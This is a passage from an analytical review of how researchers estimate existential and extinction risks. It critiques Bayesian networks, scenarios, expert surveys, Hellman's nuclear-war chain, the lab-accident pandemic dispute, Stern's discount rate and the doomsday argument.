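The assessor can also update the network without starting the assessment again, and can see from the calculation why the estimate changed. If a pandemic gets out of control, the probability of severe tension rises from 20% to 60% by Bayes' theorem, and the probability of nuclear war rises with it from 4.8% to 12.4%.

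The probabilities that a Bayesian network needs are hard to obtain. An extinction variable with six direct causes, each either present or absent, needs 64 of them. *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (Druzdzel, 2013), another 1990s paper that went online much later, describes this as a major obstacle even in ordinary applications, because there is often too little data and experts may be reluctant to give figures. It proposes accepting whatever an expert is willing to state, for example that one event is more likely than another, and treating it as a constraint on the possible probabilities. This would bring Bayesian networks closer to the imprecise probabilities of evidential reasoning.

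Rowe and Beard cite a Bayesian network that Li and colleagues built in 2010 for catastrophic floods in China, with starting probabilities from experts and other models. Floods recur, so an analyst can check such a network against later floods and correct it, which nobody could do for extinction. In 2020, Beard and colleagues rated Bayesian networks high for handling uncertainty but low for ease of use, and knew of none applied directly to existential risk. A network would probably be most useful for its intermediate variables, such as the frequency of international crises, on which there is at least some evidence.

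### Scans, scenarios and possible worlds

Environmental scanning means searching widely for developments that could affect a problem. "Environmental" refers to the problem's surroundings, not specifically to nature. Tonn's version of the method appeared in *A methodology for organizing and quantifying the results of environmental scanning exercises* (2008). The assessor builds a simple model of the system from a handful of components. She then searches for "leads" (developments that affect one or more components) and rates the impact of each lead on a numerical scale for each period of interest. Finally, she gives each rating a lower and an upper probability.

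Stiefel and Tonn had used the framework in *The Race for Evolutionary Success* (2012), which is mainly about the extinction of other species. Their model had seven factors that threaten species, including land development and climate change, and seven pathways to extinction, including habitat loss and a failure to adapt. They then scanned for trends that might help, and counted the growth of cities as one because people in dense settlements disturb less new habitat. But they noted that cities depend on food and energy from elsewhere. An assessor has to decide whether such a trend is good or bad overall before rating its size.

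Rowe and Beard class environmental scanning as a purely qualitative approach. That overlooks the ratings and probabilities in Tonn's 2008 version, but their doubt is reasonable, because an assessor needs a further argument to get from a rating of how strongly a trend affects habitat to a probability of extinction. Scanning seems better suited to finding causes that a list of familiar hazards would leave out.

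In the scenario method, the assessor imagines one way humanity could die out, then judges what share of all possible futures this scenario represents and what share of the futures that end in extinction. She repeats this until she thinks she has covered most of the ways extinction could happen, then estimates what share of all futures these scenarios make up together.

One possible anchor is the story in Tonn and MacGregor's *A singular chain of events* (2009), in which the last human dies by the year 3000. A series of catastrophes quickly reduces the population. The richer survivors retreat into enclaves and destroy the technology outside them, but the enclaves die out when their inhabitants become too old to have children and human cloning fails. People outside the enclaves keep losing resources. Natural disasters follow, and the last people suffocate when the oxygen in the atmosphere drops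 too low.

Writing such a story forces the assessor to explain how the last survivors die, a step people often skip when they move from "billions dead" to "extinction". In *The Race for Evolutionary Success*, Stiefel and Tonn thought that killing the last few people was always the unlikely part, and they admitted that this scenario required a long chain of unlikely events. A chain of ten steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before, has a probability of about one in a thousand, yet each added detail can make the story more convincing.

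The arithmetic of the method is also fragile. If a scenario always ends in extinction, the assessor's two judgments already imply a total:

$$P(\text{extinction}) = \frac{P(\text{scenario})}{P(\text{scenario} \mid \text{extinction})}.$$

Suppose she gives the scenario a probability of one in 10,000 and thinks it represents 2% of all extinction futures. The total extinction risk is then 0.5%. If she thinks it represents only 0.2% of them, the total is 5%. It is hard to see what evidence she could use to choose between these shares, because the right one depends on all the scenarios she has not thought of.

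Possible-worlds modelling uses a computer to add up the risks of extinction along many paths into the future. A model with ten turning points and three possible outcomes at each has 59,049 paths, far more than a person could consider one by one. A program can apply the same assumptions to all of them and show which turning points affect the total most. But people still have to choose the turning points and supply the probabilities, and a large number of paths adds no evidence about either. The model might therefore give a very precise answer that is no better founded than a holistic guess.

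### The nine criteria

Tonn and Stiefel judged the seven methods on nine points:

- the effort that probability assessors have to make
- the effort of putting the method into practice, including updates
- the ability to model human extinction itself
- the ability to incorporate scientific estimates of contributing events
- the transparency of inputs and outputs
- acceptability to academics, for example in soundness, familiarity and verisimilitude
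- the credibility and usefulness of the results to policymakers
- the difficulty of explaining the process and results to nonexperts
- accuracy in other contexts

Only the last of these criteria concerns whether a method has given correct answers, and it has to rely on the method's results in other subjects because nobody can check an extinction estimate. Several of the others concern how people would receive the results, which is a legitimate concern for anyone who wants to influence policy but does not show whether the results are correct. The criterion of academic acceptability combines soundness with familiarity, although a familiar method can be unsound.

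The criteria also conflict, since a method that can take in many scientific estimates will usually need more work and be harder to explain. Rowe and Beard report that Tonn and Stiefel found strengths and weaknesses in every method and gave no overall ranking. To rank the methods, Tonn and Stiefel would have needed to decide how much each criterion counts, which surely differs between a researcher who wants to understand a risk and an official who has to defend a budget.

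### The proposal to combine all the methods

Tonn and Stiefel recommended using the methods together rather than choosing the best one. Environmental scans and extinction scenarios can identify causes, which an assessor can then build into a Bayesian network. Finally, a panel of experts would look at the results of all the methods and give holistic assessments.

There is a good case for using several methods. A scenario may reveal a route to extinction that was missing from the list of threats, and a network may show that two dangers tend to occur together. If two methods give very different totals, assessors have a reason to look for the mistake. Ord and colleagues wanted several independent arguments about collider safety for similar reasons. But the seven results would not be independent if the same few people supplied the judgments for all of them. An assessor who is convinced that AI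 will be fatal will probably build that belief into both her scenarios and her network, so agreement between them would confirm very little.

Rowe and Beard objected in 2018 that the proposal neglects context, because counting past events works well for a natural hazard with a known frequency but may be worse than useless for a new technology. They accepted that an expert panel might account for this, but did not want to rely on it. In 2020, Beard and colleagues added that the panel would make different perspectives more alike, lose insight and introduce bias. They also feared that the extra work would discourage researchers, and preferred to let people choose the method that suited their purpose.

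The objection seems right for a single hazard. Suppose the geological record implies a one in 100,000 chance of extinction by asteroid per century, and an expert's holistic guess is one in 1,000. If a panel averaged the two, its estimate would be about fifty times higher than the record supports. A sensible panel would ignore the guess, so there would be little point in collecting it.

Tonn and Stiefel wanted to estimate the total risk of extinction. No one method suits asteroids, pandemics and AI equally well, so estimating the total means combining different kinds of evidence. Stern needed a single figure for his discount rate, which separate studies would not have given him. Beard and colleagues call for an integrated assessment of existential risk, which makes it harder for them to reject combination altogether. Structured elicitation, the alternative they favour, also often involves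 showing experts other people's estimates and asking them to reconsider their own.

The weak part of the proposal is its last step. After using six more explicit methods, the panel would return to the seventh, holistic judgment, and readers would again be unable to see how the experts got from the evidence to the number. In the example above, evidential reasoning put the probability of extinction between 0.29 and 0.63. If the panel then said 0.4, nobody could tell from this figure that a third of the total had been uncommitted. The organisers could mostly avoid this loss of insight by publishing each result separately and asking the panel to give a range and explain its reasons.

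The worry about bias is harder to answer. The Forecasting Research Institute offered participants in its 2022 tournament money for persuading others, but their estimates barely changed after discussion. People who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for pandemics and nuclear weapons. This suggests that a general outlook influences many individual estimates, and experts might bring the same outlook to a final panel. The evidence is indirect because the tournament did not show participants the results of seven methods, and a panel might take a well-built network more seriously than an opponent's argument.

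Nobody seems to have tried this. In 2020, Beard and colleagues reviewed the literature on existential risk and found no good examples of the whole evidence approach, evidential reasoning or extinction scenarios being used, so a panel would have had few results to consider.

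## Rowe and Beard trace published numbers to their sources, 2018

Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, started from published numbers, whereas Tonn and Stiefel had compared methods in the abstract. Their 2018 working paper includes a review of methods and a table of ratings that they later revised. Its most useful part is the appendix, an annotated catalogue of 32 entries under eleven headings, from nuclear war to "Unknown Consequences".

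To find the estimates, Rowe and Beard searched three bibliographies: a 2015 list of resources on existential risk by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, the references in Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report, and an early version of the Doomsday Database, a semi-automated system for finding relevant publications. They also followed up citations and asked colleagues. This kind of search finds numbers already circulating in the field, so it suits a study of where those numbers came from but does not produce a representative sample.

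Each entry gives the source, the probability and the method, often with a comment on the inputs, and some of these comments undermine the estimate. For example, the note on the writer Phil Torres's method ends "No source given." Torres had stated that a supervolcano capable of causing a "volcanic winter" erupts about once every 50,000 years.

Many entries are not estimates of existential risk. One is the chance that a particular asteroid would hit the Earth (1 in 63,000), and another is a 5% chance that global warming will stay below 2°C by 2100. The catalogue also mislabels a figure from a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. It lists 18% as the probability that human-level AI would lead to extinction, but the survey question, which Rowe and Beard quote, was about "existential catastrophe" and had respondents assume that such AI would exist.

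The entries also depend on one another. Ten of the 32 come from Pamlin and Armstrong, who are the only source for four of the hazards. The informal Oxford survey of 2008 has its own entry and is a stated source for at least five others.

### What a probability is for

Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses of a probability. Prediction requires an accurate figure, for example to compare the costs and benefits of a safety measure. Prioritisation requires only a ranking, so that a government knows which of two catastrophes is more likely. Coordination requires even less accuracy. People may agree on a placeholder value or an upper bound so that they can get on with other work, or they may use a number to draw the attention of an audience that expects one.

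The distinction is useful, but the last two purposes are harder to meet than they look. A ranking is reliable only if the errors are smaller than the gap between the risks, and some errors in the catalogue span many orders of magnitude. A number chosen because others would accept it may provide very little information about the hazard.

Rowe and Beard therefore warn against using estimates "out of context". An estimate is in context when it directly helps someone decide how to spend resources on reducing a risk. A much cruder figure is enough for setting a discount rate or justifying more research, but problems arise when a later reader treats that figure as a prediction. Rowe and Beard recommend that authors state the purpose of each probability next to it.

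Policymakers and journalists also misuse ranges, often by replacing a range with its midpoint or one of its ends. Barrett and colleagues' range for an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia was 0.001% to 7% a year. The midpoint, about 3.5%, would make such a war 97% likely within a century, while the lower end would make it 0.1% likely. Other readers conclude from such a wide range that nobody knows anything, so they ignore the risk. Rowe and Beard think an upper end as high as 7% is instead a reason to pay more attention. This seems right, at least until someone finds evidence that lowers the upper end.

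They also doubt that a number is always better than none. An overconfident estimate may reflect its author's biases and lead to worse decisions than a description of the causes would. After the study, Beard felt that it is sometimes best not to put this kind of number on a risk. One of Beard's reasons is that nobody has a good model of how humanity would die out. Another is that dangers set each other off. For example, a pandemic might bring down a government that has nuclear weapons, and somebody might then use them. A total would count this twice if one analyst included it under pandemics and another under nuclear war, and would omit it if each left it to the other.

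These are good reasons to distrust a bare number, but they don't remove the need to compare risks. A foundation that spends more on pandemics than on asteroids has already made a judgment about them, even if it never writes it down. By 2020, Beard and colleagues were arguing that setting priorities requires quantification.

### Hellman's chain from Cuba to nuclear war

Martin Hellman's 2008 estimate is the easiest entry to take apart because he showed every step. He restated the calculation in Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for a course he taught in 2012. To keep the analysis manageable, he considered only one route to nuclear war, a crisis over Cuba comparable to that of 1962, and multiplied four numbers:

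$$0.06 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times (0.1 \text{ to } 0.5) \times (0.1 \text{ to } 0.5) = 0.0002 \text{ to } 0.005.$$

The result is a 0.02% to 0.5% chance of full-scale nuclear war each year.

Hellman got the first two numbers by counting past events. He found three in fifty years that could have started a Cuban crisis, or 0.06 a year: the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the later American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Only the first led to a crisis, so the second number is one-third.

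The other two numbers are opinions. The third number is the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%. Hellman used 10% as his lower figure because Bundy had not known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet forces on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to think 1% is too low, but it does not justify choosing 10% in particular. With Bundy's figure, the bottom of the final range would be ten times lower, at 0.002% a year.

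The fourth number, the chance that the first use of a nuclear weapon leads to full-scale war, has the weakest support. Kennedy may have meant full-scale war when he gave his odds. If so, the third number already includes the chance of escalation, and multiplying by the fourth discounts for it twice. In the Stanford University handout, Hellman acknowledges this possibility and says he included the extra factor to avoid seeming alarmist. Without that factor, the range would be 0.2% to 1% a year.

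Rowe and Beard also object that Hellman left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973, apparently for the same reason. The handout suggests a simpler explanation, which is that neither was a crisis over Cuba. The omission also matters less than one might expect, because the number of initiating events cancels out:

$$\frac{3}{50} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{50}.$$

Hellman's rate of major crises would still have been 2% a year if he had added ten more events that did not become major crises, but adding a second crisis as grave as the Cuban Missile Crisis would have doubled it. Berlin is a plausible candidate, since Soviet and American tanks faced each other there and, according to a US Army history, tensions nearly escalated to war.

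A bigger problem is that the 2% is based on a single crisis. If crises occur independently and at a constant rate, one in fifty years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 0.05% to 11% a year. Hellman mentioned 1% and 4% as alternatives, but he treated the 2% as exact in his published range, which includes only the uncertainty in the two opinions.

Other estimates relied on these choices. Barrett and colleagues used Hellman's 2% as the most likely rate of US–Russian crises in their fault tree, and his 6% as the maximum. In 2011, Hellman gave a 10% chance of a nuclear war in the next century, which Rowe and Beard trace back to his 2008 analysis. That analysis implies between 2% and 39% over a century. In a summary published alongside a petition for more thorough studies, Hellman had stressed that this range was a lower bound on the total risk, because it covered only one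 cause of war. Rowe and Beard think he chose the 10% figure to win agreement, and that nobody should take it as his best estimate.

In 2020, Beard and colleagues wrote that Hellman "openly cherry picks evidence". That is harsh, since a reader can easily undo his choices, but they did lower his estimate, and he later abandoned the approach. In a later book chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman replaced the first two steps with a single rate of major crises, to leave less room for error and unconscious bias. He also aimed to be as accurate as possible instead of choosing cautious values to avoid appearing alarmist. His new estimate was about 1% a year, twice the top of the old range. The chapter gives the 2008 range for the third step as 1% to 50%, but the lower end must be 10% to reproduce the published minimum of 0.02%.

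### Laboratory accidents and a factor of two billion

The dispute over influenza research has a shorter chain and a much larger disagreement. For the first of their two steps, Lipsitch and Inglesby took the 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year from American records, which showed four infections in just under 2,044 laboratory-years. They also calculated a rate per worker from laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had reported three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about 317 full-time years, so the rate was about 1% per worker per year.

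Multiplying this rate by the second step, the 5% to 60% chance of global spread, gives 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year, compared with 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. The two versions are hard to reconcile, because if both rates held in the same laboratories, the average laboratory would have a fifth of a full-time worker. The records come from different workplaces, which probably also had different reporting standards.

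Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, replied that general accident records say little about a laboratory like his. His staff worked in pairs, handled the virus only inside closed cabinets and isolators, wore protective masks, and had been vaccinated against the strain. He reduced both probabilities to allow for such measures:

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
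|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, per worker per year | 1% | 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 |
| Spread from an infected worker | 5% to 60% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 |
| Both | 0.05% to 0.6% | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ to 3 × 10⁻¹² | 2 billion |

The ratio is the same at both ends of the ranges, so Fouchier seems to have taken the 5% to 60% range from his opponents and scaled it down. The gap is therefore more than nine orders of magnitude. Beard and colleagues say "over seven", which results from comparing the lowest figure per laboratory-year with Fouchier's highest per worker-year. The correct comparison gives a gap about sixty times larger.

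The two calculations also have different endpoints. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of a pandemic, but Fouchier estimated the chance that an infected worker passes the virus on, which would not always start a pandemic. His best-known figure is that this would happen less than once in 33 billion years, which follows from his upper probability if about ten people work in the laboratory. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, quotes a summary by Daniel Rozell that instead gives 33 billion years as the expected wait for a laboratory-induced pandemic.

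The same summary gives an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, based on a pandemic that kills 2 million to 1.4 billion people. The lower end should be 200, which is 0.01% of 2 million. The 2,000 comes from using the higher probability at both ends. None of these death tolls approaches extinction, so the dispute concerns an event that might, at most, be an early step towards an existential catastrophe.

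Could Fouchier's laboratory really be that safe? Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, accepted that American laboratories working with the most dangerous agents had reported no accidental viral infections from 2004 to 2010. They pointed to infections in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and to widespread underreporting. They also applied a standard rule for events that have not yet happened. If nobody has seen an event in *n* years of observation, the yearly probability could still be as high as about 3/*n*, since

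$$\left(1 - \frac{3}{n}\right)^n \approx 5\%.$$

With no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper limit would be about 0.15%, hardly better than the original 0.2%. Showing directly that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per worker would require observing about 30 million worker-years without an infection.

Neither Fouchier nor anyone else could have had that kind of evidence. According to Rowe and Beard, he conceded that the size of the safety improvement was unknown and assumed a factor of at least ten. Multiplying several such factors is valid only if each measure keeps its full effect when the others have failed, but a careless worker might both tear a glove and fail to report a fever. The argument about flawed safety cases that Ord and colleagues made in 2008 also applies here. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning is wrong, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure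 is right in that case, the risk is at least 5 × 10⁻⁷ per worker-year, more than 100,000 times his upper estimate.

He is probably right that his laboratory is safer than average, so the accident records may well overstate its risk by a factor of ten or a hundred, but a factor of two billion is hard to justify. Even a low risk per laboratory adds up across many laboratories. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were working in 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate per laboratory, together they would have a 1.4% to 13% chance of causing a pandemic over ten years.

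### Stern's discount rate

Stern's figure of 0.1% a year appears in his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British Treasury, and the catalogue lists it under climate change as a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the century. As Rowe and Beard point out, it has nothing to do with climate change. Stern needed to decide how much the welfare of future people should count. He thought that it should count as much as that of people alive now, except that future people might never exist. If the chance of extinction is δ each year, the weight on welfare *t* years from now is the probability that humanity is still there to enjoy it:

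$$w(t) = e^{-\delta t}.$$

At 0.1% a year, welfare a century away has a weight of 0.905.

Rowe and Beard say Stern chose the number to give the highest discount rate he thought he could justify. Many economists wanted a higher rate, which would have made future climate damage look less important and weakened his case for action. Going as high as he could made his conclusion harder to attack. Rowe and Beard also think he was strongly influenced by Rees, who gave civilisation even odds without saying how he derived them.

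Rowe and Beard offer no direct evidence of Stern's motives, but the wording of the Stern Review fits their account. In discussing discounting, the Review notes that an extinction risk of 0.1% a year implies an almost 10% chance of extinction within a century, which it calls high. It adds that humanity's survival so far would be remarkable if the rate had also applied in the past. This is an understatement, since the chance of lasting 200,000 years at that rate is about one in 10⁸⁷. Humanity's past survival does not rule out such a rate now that nuclear weapons exist, but the Review did not try to derive the figure from modern dangers.

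A rough figure was good enough for Stern's purpose. If the true risk were 0.01% a year instead of his 0.1%, the weight on welfare a century away would rise from 0.905 to 0.990, an increase of less than a tenth. The chance of extinction in that century would fall from 9.5% to 1%. The same error would therefore hardly matter for a discount rate over that period but would badly distort an estimate of extinction risk, which is how people have since used the number. Beard has compared Stern's figure with the British death rate of about 0.8% a year. On Stern's figure, a person would be about an eighth as likely to die in a human extinction as from everything else.

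### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's one in 10,000

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie asked whether preventing biological catastrophes would be cost-effective. They estimated the risk in three ways, and the second shows most clearly how one guess can determine a result.

They started from a detailed report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which they read as putting the annual chance of a pandemic from an accident in American research at 0.002% to 0.1%. Gryphon had judged deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, so they doubled this. They assumed that a quarter of the relevant research took place in the United States, so they multiplied by four. The result was a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe:

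$$(1.6 \times 10^{-4} \text{ to } 8 \times 10^{-3}) \times 10^{-4} = 1.6 \times 10^{-8} \text{ to } 8 \times 10^{-7} \text{ a year}.$$

Rowe and Beard could not find the first pair of probabilities stated explicitly in the Gryphon report, so even the best-documented input involves some interpretation. The last input has no documentation. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called it a conservative guess, meaning a low one. If the true proportion were one in 100, the resulting estimate would be a hundred times higher.

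Other entries in the catalogue show how widely plausible guesses vary. In the 2008 survey, the median chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic was 1/15 of the median chance that one would kill a million people. For natural pandemics, the proportion was 1/1,200. Pamlin and Armstrong's figures imply that only 1 in 50,000 of the pandemics severe enough to threaten civilisation would lead to the worst outcome. These proportions refer to different events, and dividing one median by another is crude. Still, they differ by a factor of more than 3,000, compared with a factor of 50 for the range that Millett and Snyder-Beattie took from Gryphon. One in 10,000 is also not clearly conservative, since Pamlin and Armstrong's proportion is lower.

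A second calculation in the same paper concerns terrorism with chemical or biological weapons. It assumes one attack a year and a power law for the number of deaths, which means that the probability of at least *x* deaths falls as a fixed power of *x*. Rowe and Beard describe the key parameter as a ratio of 0.5 for each tenfold increase in deaths. The published answer only comes out if 0.5 is the exponent:

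$$P(\text{at least } 5 \text{ billion deaths}) = (5 \times 10^9)^{-0.5} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-5}.$$

Millett and Snyder-Beattie then guessed that 10% of such attacks would end in extinction, which gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Rowe and Beard's description would give a result nearly a hundred times higher. The calculation also assumes that the pattern holds from attacks that killed a handful of people up to one that kills most of the world, although real attackers might run into limits long before reaching that scale.

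Their remaining approach quoted the 2008 survey, whose median for extinction by an engineered pandemic was 2% by 2100. That averages about 0.02% a year, or between 270 and 14,000 times the Gryphon-based result. The difference did not matter much for their purpose, which was to show that preventing pandemics is worth paying for even if the risk is small. A deliberately low figure is the right choice for that argument. Rowe and Beard therefore class the one in 10,000 as a number for coordination.

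### Pamlin and Armstrong's paired figures

Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation covers far more hazards than any of the other sources. It gives most of them a pair of probabilities, like the two for nuclear war: one for an "infinite threshold" event, which could set off a collapse and later something worse, and one for "infinite impact", the extinction or permanent ruin that might follow. These are the figures in the catalogue, with the ratio between them added:

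| Hazard | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact | Implied chance of going from the first to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% | 1 in 500 |
| Unknown risks | 5% | 0.1% | 1 in 50 |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
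| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | – | – |
| Asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 1 in 77 |
| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 1 in 67 |
| Artificial intelligence | 0 to 10% | 0 to 10% | – |

All the periods are a hundred years except the one for climate change. The pairing improves on a single number because it stops readers from treating every nuclear war as the end of humanity. It also shows how much depends on the last column. Pamlin and Armstrong would need a reason to think that a threatening asteroid impact is 13 times more likely than a threatening nuclear war to lead to the worst outcome, since both would do much of their damage by darkening the sky, but the catalogue doesn't record one.

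Rowe and Beard describe the method as expert opinion and quote the report's account of two workshops, one with risk experts at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and one with people from the financial sector in London. But the quoted passage says that participants discussed which challenges to include, not that anyone gave a probability.

The sources listed for particular hazards are often weak. For nuclear war, the catalogue has only the home pages of Metabiota and InSTEDD, two organisations known mainly for work on epidemics, so either the report or the catalogue may have attached the wrong references. For AI, the sources are the 2008 survey and a blog post with its comments. The survey is also the only source for the unknown risks, although it reported no median for them. One of the sources for nanotechnology concluded that there was not enough information for a risk analysis, yet the report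 gives an estimate of 0.8%. No sources appear for supervolcanoes.

Estimates of asteroid risk are much better referenced and can at least be compared with others. The astronomer Clark Chapman's estimate of one in ten million a year comes to 0.001% a century, about eight times Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.00013%. That difference is small for this field, but still too large to justify giving the probability to two significant figures.

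### A hierarchy of evidence

Having seen how uneven the numbers were, Rowe and Beard proposed ranking them. Medicine has hierarchies of evidence, in which a well-run randomised trial counts for more than a doctor's impression. Rowe and Beard wanted something similar for probabilities, ordered by how arbitrary the process behind each one is. Their sketch runs roughly as follows, from the least arbitrary to the most:

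1. frequencies of past events
2. judgments that draw on substantial evidence and follow a clear method
3. combined opinions of several experts
4. the opinion of a single expert
5. an intuitive guess

Rowe and Beard say researchers should aim as high on this list as the hazard allows, and accept that the upper levels may be unattainable for AI. They also prefer a structured procedure to one expert's reflection. In the Delphi method, for example, experts revise their answers after seeing anonymous summaries of each other's reasons.

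This is a sensible rule of thumb, and it would have stopped people from citing Stern as evidence, but it is much less helpful with harder cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and Fouchier's both start from accident records, so they might share the top level, although they differ by a factor of two billion. Hellman's chain has two numbers from the top of the list and two from near the bottom, and Rowe and Beard do not say where such a mixture belongs. Grading a chain by its weakest important number is the obvious rule, but it would put the calculation that Millett and Snyder-Beattie based on Gryphon at the same level as a guess, despite the detailed report behind it. That seems harsh but fair for the final probability of extinction. It would be wrong for the intermediate probability of a pandemic, which deserves a separate grade.

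A less arbitrary estimate can also be less relevant. The rate of past influenza pandemics is a frequency, but it may be a poor guide to an engineered virus, and an informed guess could be closer to the truth. Rowe and Beard say that extrapolation can be worse than useless for new technologies, so the order of the list would have to change with the hazard. Medical reviewers face a milder version of this problem and mark down trials that were badly run or studied the wrong patients. They can also compare weaker kinds of study with later trials to see whether the weaker kinds tend to mislead. Nobody can make that check for extinction, so a hierarchy of existential risk estimates has to rely on results from other fields.

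To be usable, the scheme would need a test of arbitrariness on which two reviewers would agree. Reviewers could, for example, ask how much the result would change if another competent person made the undocumented choices. Hellman's result would change by a factor of ten if he had kept Bundy's 1%, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's would change by a factor of a hundred or more with a different guess about extinction.

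Rowe and Beard also propose following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which accompanies many of its probabilities with a level of confidence based on the amount of evidence and the agreement among experts. An author could then express high confidence in an asteroid estimate and low confidence in one for AI, even if the two numbers were the same. The IPCC's verbal scale for probabilities would be less suitable, because its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%. All of Pamlin and Armstrong's figures for infinite impact, except the one for AI, would fall into that category.

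## Beard, Rowe and Fox rate ten methods, 2020

Rowe and Beard had only sketched their hierarchy of evidence. With James Fox, they then sorted a larger collection of estimates by method and graded the methods. They count 66 sources in the body of their article, while the summary in the 2024 reprint gives a total of 67 claims across 13 kinds of hazard. Two works share the number 4 in the article's notes, which may explain the difference. The 66 sources are not all separate publications. The 2008 Oxford survey has five of the numbers, apparently because it gave figures for several hazards.

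The grades cover four criteria, with three questions behind each:

- Rigour: can the method draw on a broad range of information and expertise, does it have a suitable way of turning this into a judgment, and can it easily take in new information or combine judgments?
- Uncertainty: does the method let assessors state how confident they are, does it avoid ignoring or compounding sources of uncertainty, and does it help them notice and overcome bias?
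- Accessibility: how much time does the method take, how much expertise does the lead researcher need, and what else stands in the way?
- Utility: do scientists and others find the results credible, do the results include useful numbers, and do they offer further insight into the risk and how to manage it?

The possible grades are Very Low, Low, Medium and High. Beard, Rowe and Fox graded accessibility for the small interdisciplinary groups that are usual in this field, so a large agency might find the same methods manageable. None of the twelve questions covers whether a method has given accurate answers elsewhere, which was one of Tonn and Stiefel's nine criteria.

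Beard and colleagues gave these grades, with an asterisk where they were less sure:

| Method | Where researchers had used it | Accessibility | Rigour | Uncertainty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Existential risk overall | High | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Asteroids, volcanoes, space weather, pandemics, nuclear war, particle physics | High | Low | Low | Low |
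| Fault trees | Nuclear war, AI | Medium* | Medium | Low | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | Nowhere yet | Low | High/Medium | High | Medium* |
| Adapted large models | Climate, pandemics, asteroids | Very Low | High | High | High |
| Individual judgment | Existential risk overall, nuclear war, climate, asteroids | High | Low/Medium | Very Low | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Existential risk overall, AI, nuclear war | Medium* | Medium | Low | Low |
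| Weighted aggregation | Nowhere yet | Low | Low/Medium | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Existential risk overall, pandemics, nuclear war | Low | High/Medium | Medium* | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Existential risk overall | Medium* | Medium | Low | Low |

They conclude that no method is best for every purpose. The highest-scoring methods are Bayesian networks, adapted models and "enhanced solicitation", their name for elicitation in which the organisers try to improve the experts' answers. All three are hard to use. They say that toy models and surveys perform best among the more accessible methods, but in their own table fault trees match surveys on three criteria and score higher on utility, and prediction markets have the same grades as surveys.

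### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter, Richard Gott and John Leslie developed, is the main analytical approach. One version treats a person alive today as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far and that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A random person is a thousand times more likely to hold any particular place among the first 200 billion births if the total is the smaller one. Someone who had given the smaller total a 1% chance should then, by Bayes' theorem, raise it to

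$$\frac{0.01 \times 1000}{0.01 \times 1000 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 91\%.$$

A common objection is that a person is also more likely to exist at all if more people will ever live. This favours the larger total by a factor of a thousand, which cancels the shift and puts the answer back at 1%. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, tried to get around the objection by allowing for civilisations on other planets. A universe can contain more observers because it has more civilisations, so a preference for many observers implies nothing about the size of this one. Simpson derived a simple formula for the chance that humanity ends before another *B* people are born, where *r* is the number born so far:

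$$P = \frac{B}{B + r}.$$

At 140 million births a year, another century would add 14 billion people. With *r* at 100 billion, the chance of extinction in that time is about 12%. Simpson let *r* vary by a factor of three in either direction and found a 13% chance that humanity will not survive the twenty-first century, or roughly 0.2% a year. Beard and colleagues cite Simpson's paper for a 20% chance of extinction in the next century, apparently because they multiplied 0.2% by a hundred. The formula gives about 14% for a full century, even with the uncertainty in *r*.

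That slip is small compared with the gap between versions of the argument. Gott's version gives a 2.5% chance that humanity will end within 5,100 years, while Simpson's gives a risk several times higher within a single century. They differ because Gott counted years and Simpson counted births, which have been much more frequent in recent centuries. Neither estimate would change if every government dismantled its nuclear weapons. These problems help explain why the method scored Very Low on everything except accessibility.

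Beard and colleagues still think such arguments can be useful for choosing a prior, which is how Leslie used them. But it seems unwise to take a prior from an argument whose basic assumption philosophers still dispute when there is so little later evidence to correct the prior.

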